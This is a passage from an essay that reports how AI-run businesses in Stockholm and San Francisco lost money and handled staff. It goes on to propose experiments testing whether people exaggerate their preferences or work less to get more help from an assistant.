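In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an AI agent that uses Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made only $5,700 in sales. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. Andon Labs attributed the mistakes to the model's limited memory of its earlier orders and hoped that setup costs explained much of the loss. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on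 most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna, had similar trouble. Luna started with $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny September afternoon, with $60,000 left. With hardly any customers, the shop can't be losing much to haggling.

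Luna's dealings with its staff are closer to the Samaritan's dilemma. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna dismissed them. Luna had lost track of a policy it had written. Slashdot quotes another employee, who sometimes ignored Luna's instructions but praised its flexibility when people needed time off.

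A lenient manager may have given the first employee a reason to be late, as the aunt gave her nephew a reason to work less. But many people are late for human managers too, and nobody has published what this employee thought Luna would do. Forgetting a rule also has different causes from being too kind to enforce it, and a better memory alone might fix the forgetting.

In all of these businesses, the direct financial loss fell on whoever had put up the money, presumably the companies running the experiments. The customers who got free tungsten or a free fish benefited. An assistant that cared only about customers would have seen nothing wrong with this, at least until the shop ran out of money and could no longer serve them. The losses were also small for the companies, which wanted to find out what would go wrong. A small shopkeeper who relied on such an agent for a living would be much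 worse off.

### Catching people in a lie

Most of these studies measure whether people return favours, which is only indirectly related to whether they would mislead an assistant about what they want. The machines in the economic games never had to work out anyone's preferences, and the most a person could earn by cheating in the Trust game was two dollars. People might be more honest than the games suggest, because lying about oneself can feel worse than keeping some points, but they might be less honest if much more were at stake, such as a month of someone's help. Earlier research on hostile raters shows what a determined liar could do to a model, but not how many users would want to.

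Real users are hard to study because nobody else knows what they truly want. An experimenter could avoid this problem by assigning preferences, for example by giving each of three people an ideal temperature and paying them more the closer the shared heating came to it. An assistant would ask them for their ideals and set the heating to the average of their answers in some groups and to the median in others. The experimenter could then measure any exaggeration by comparing each person's answer with their assigned ideal.

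If the theory is right, people should learn to exaggerate when the temperature is set to the average of their answers but not when it is set to the median, and someone with an assistant to themselves should tell it the truth. In some groups, a person could collect the answers instead of an AI and set the temperature by the same rule. If people exaggerated more to the AI, that would suggest that the lack of guilt in the American experiments extends to lying.

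The same method could test whether people work less to get more help. Pairs of participants could earn money from a dull task, and an assistant would then divide a bonus between them, either equally or in a way that evened out their earnings. Anyone who slowed down only under the second rule would be responding to the prospect of help, since the work and the total bonus would be the same under both.
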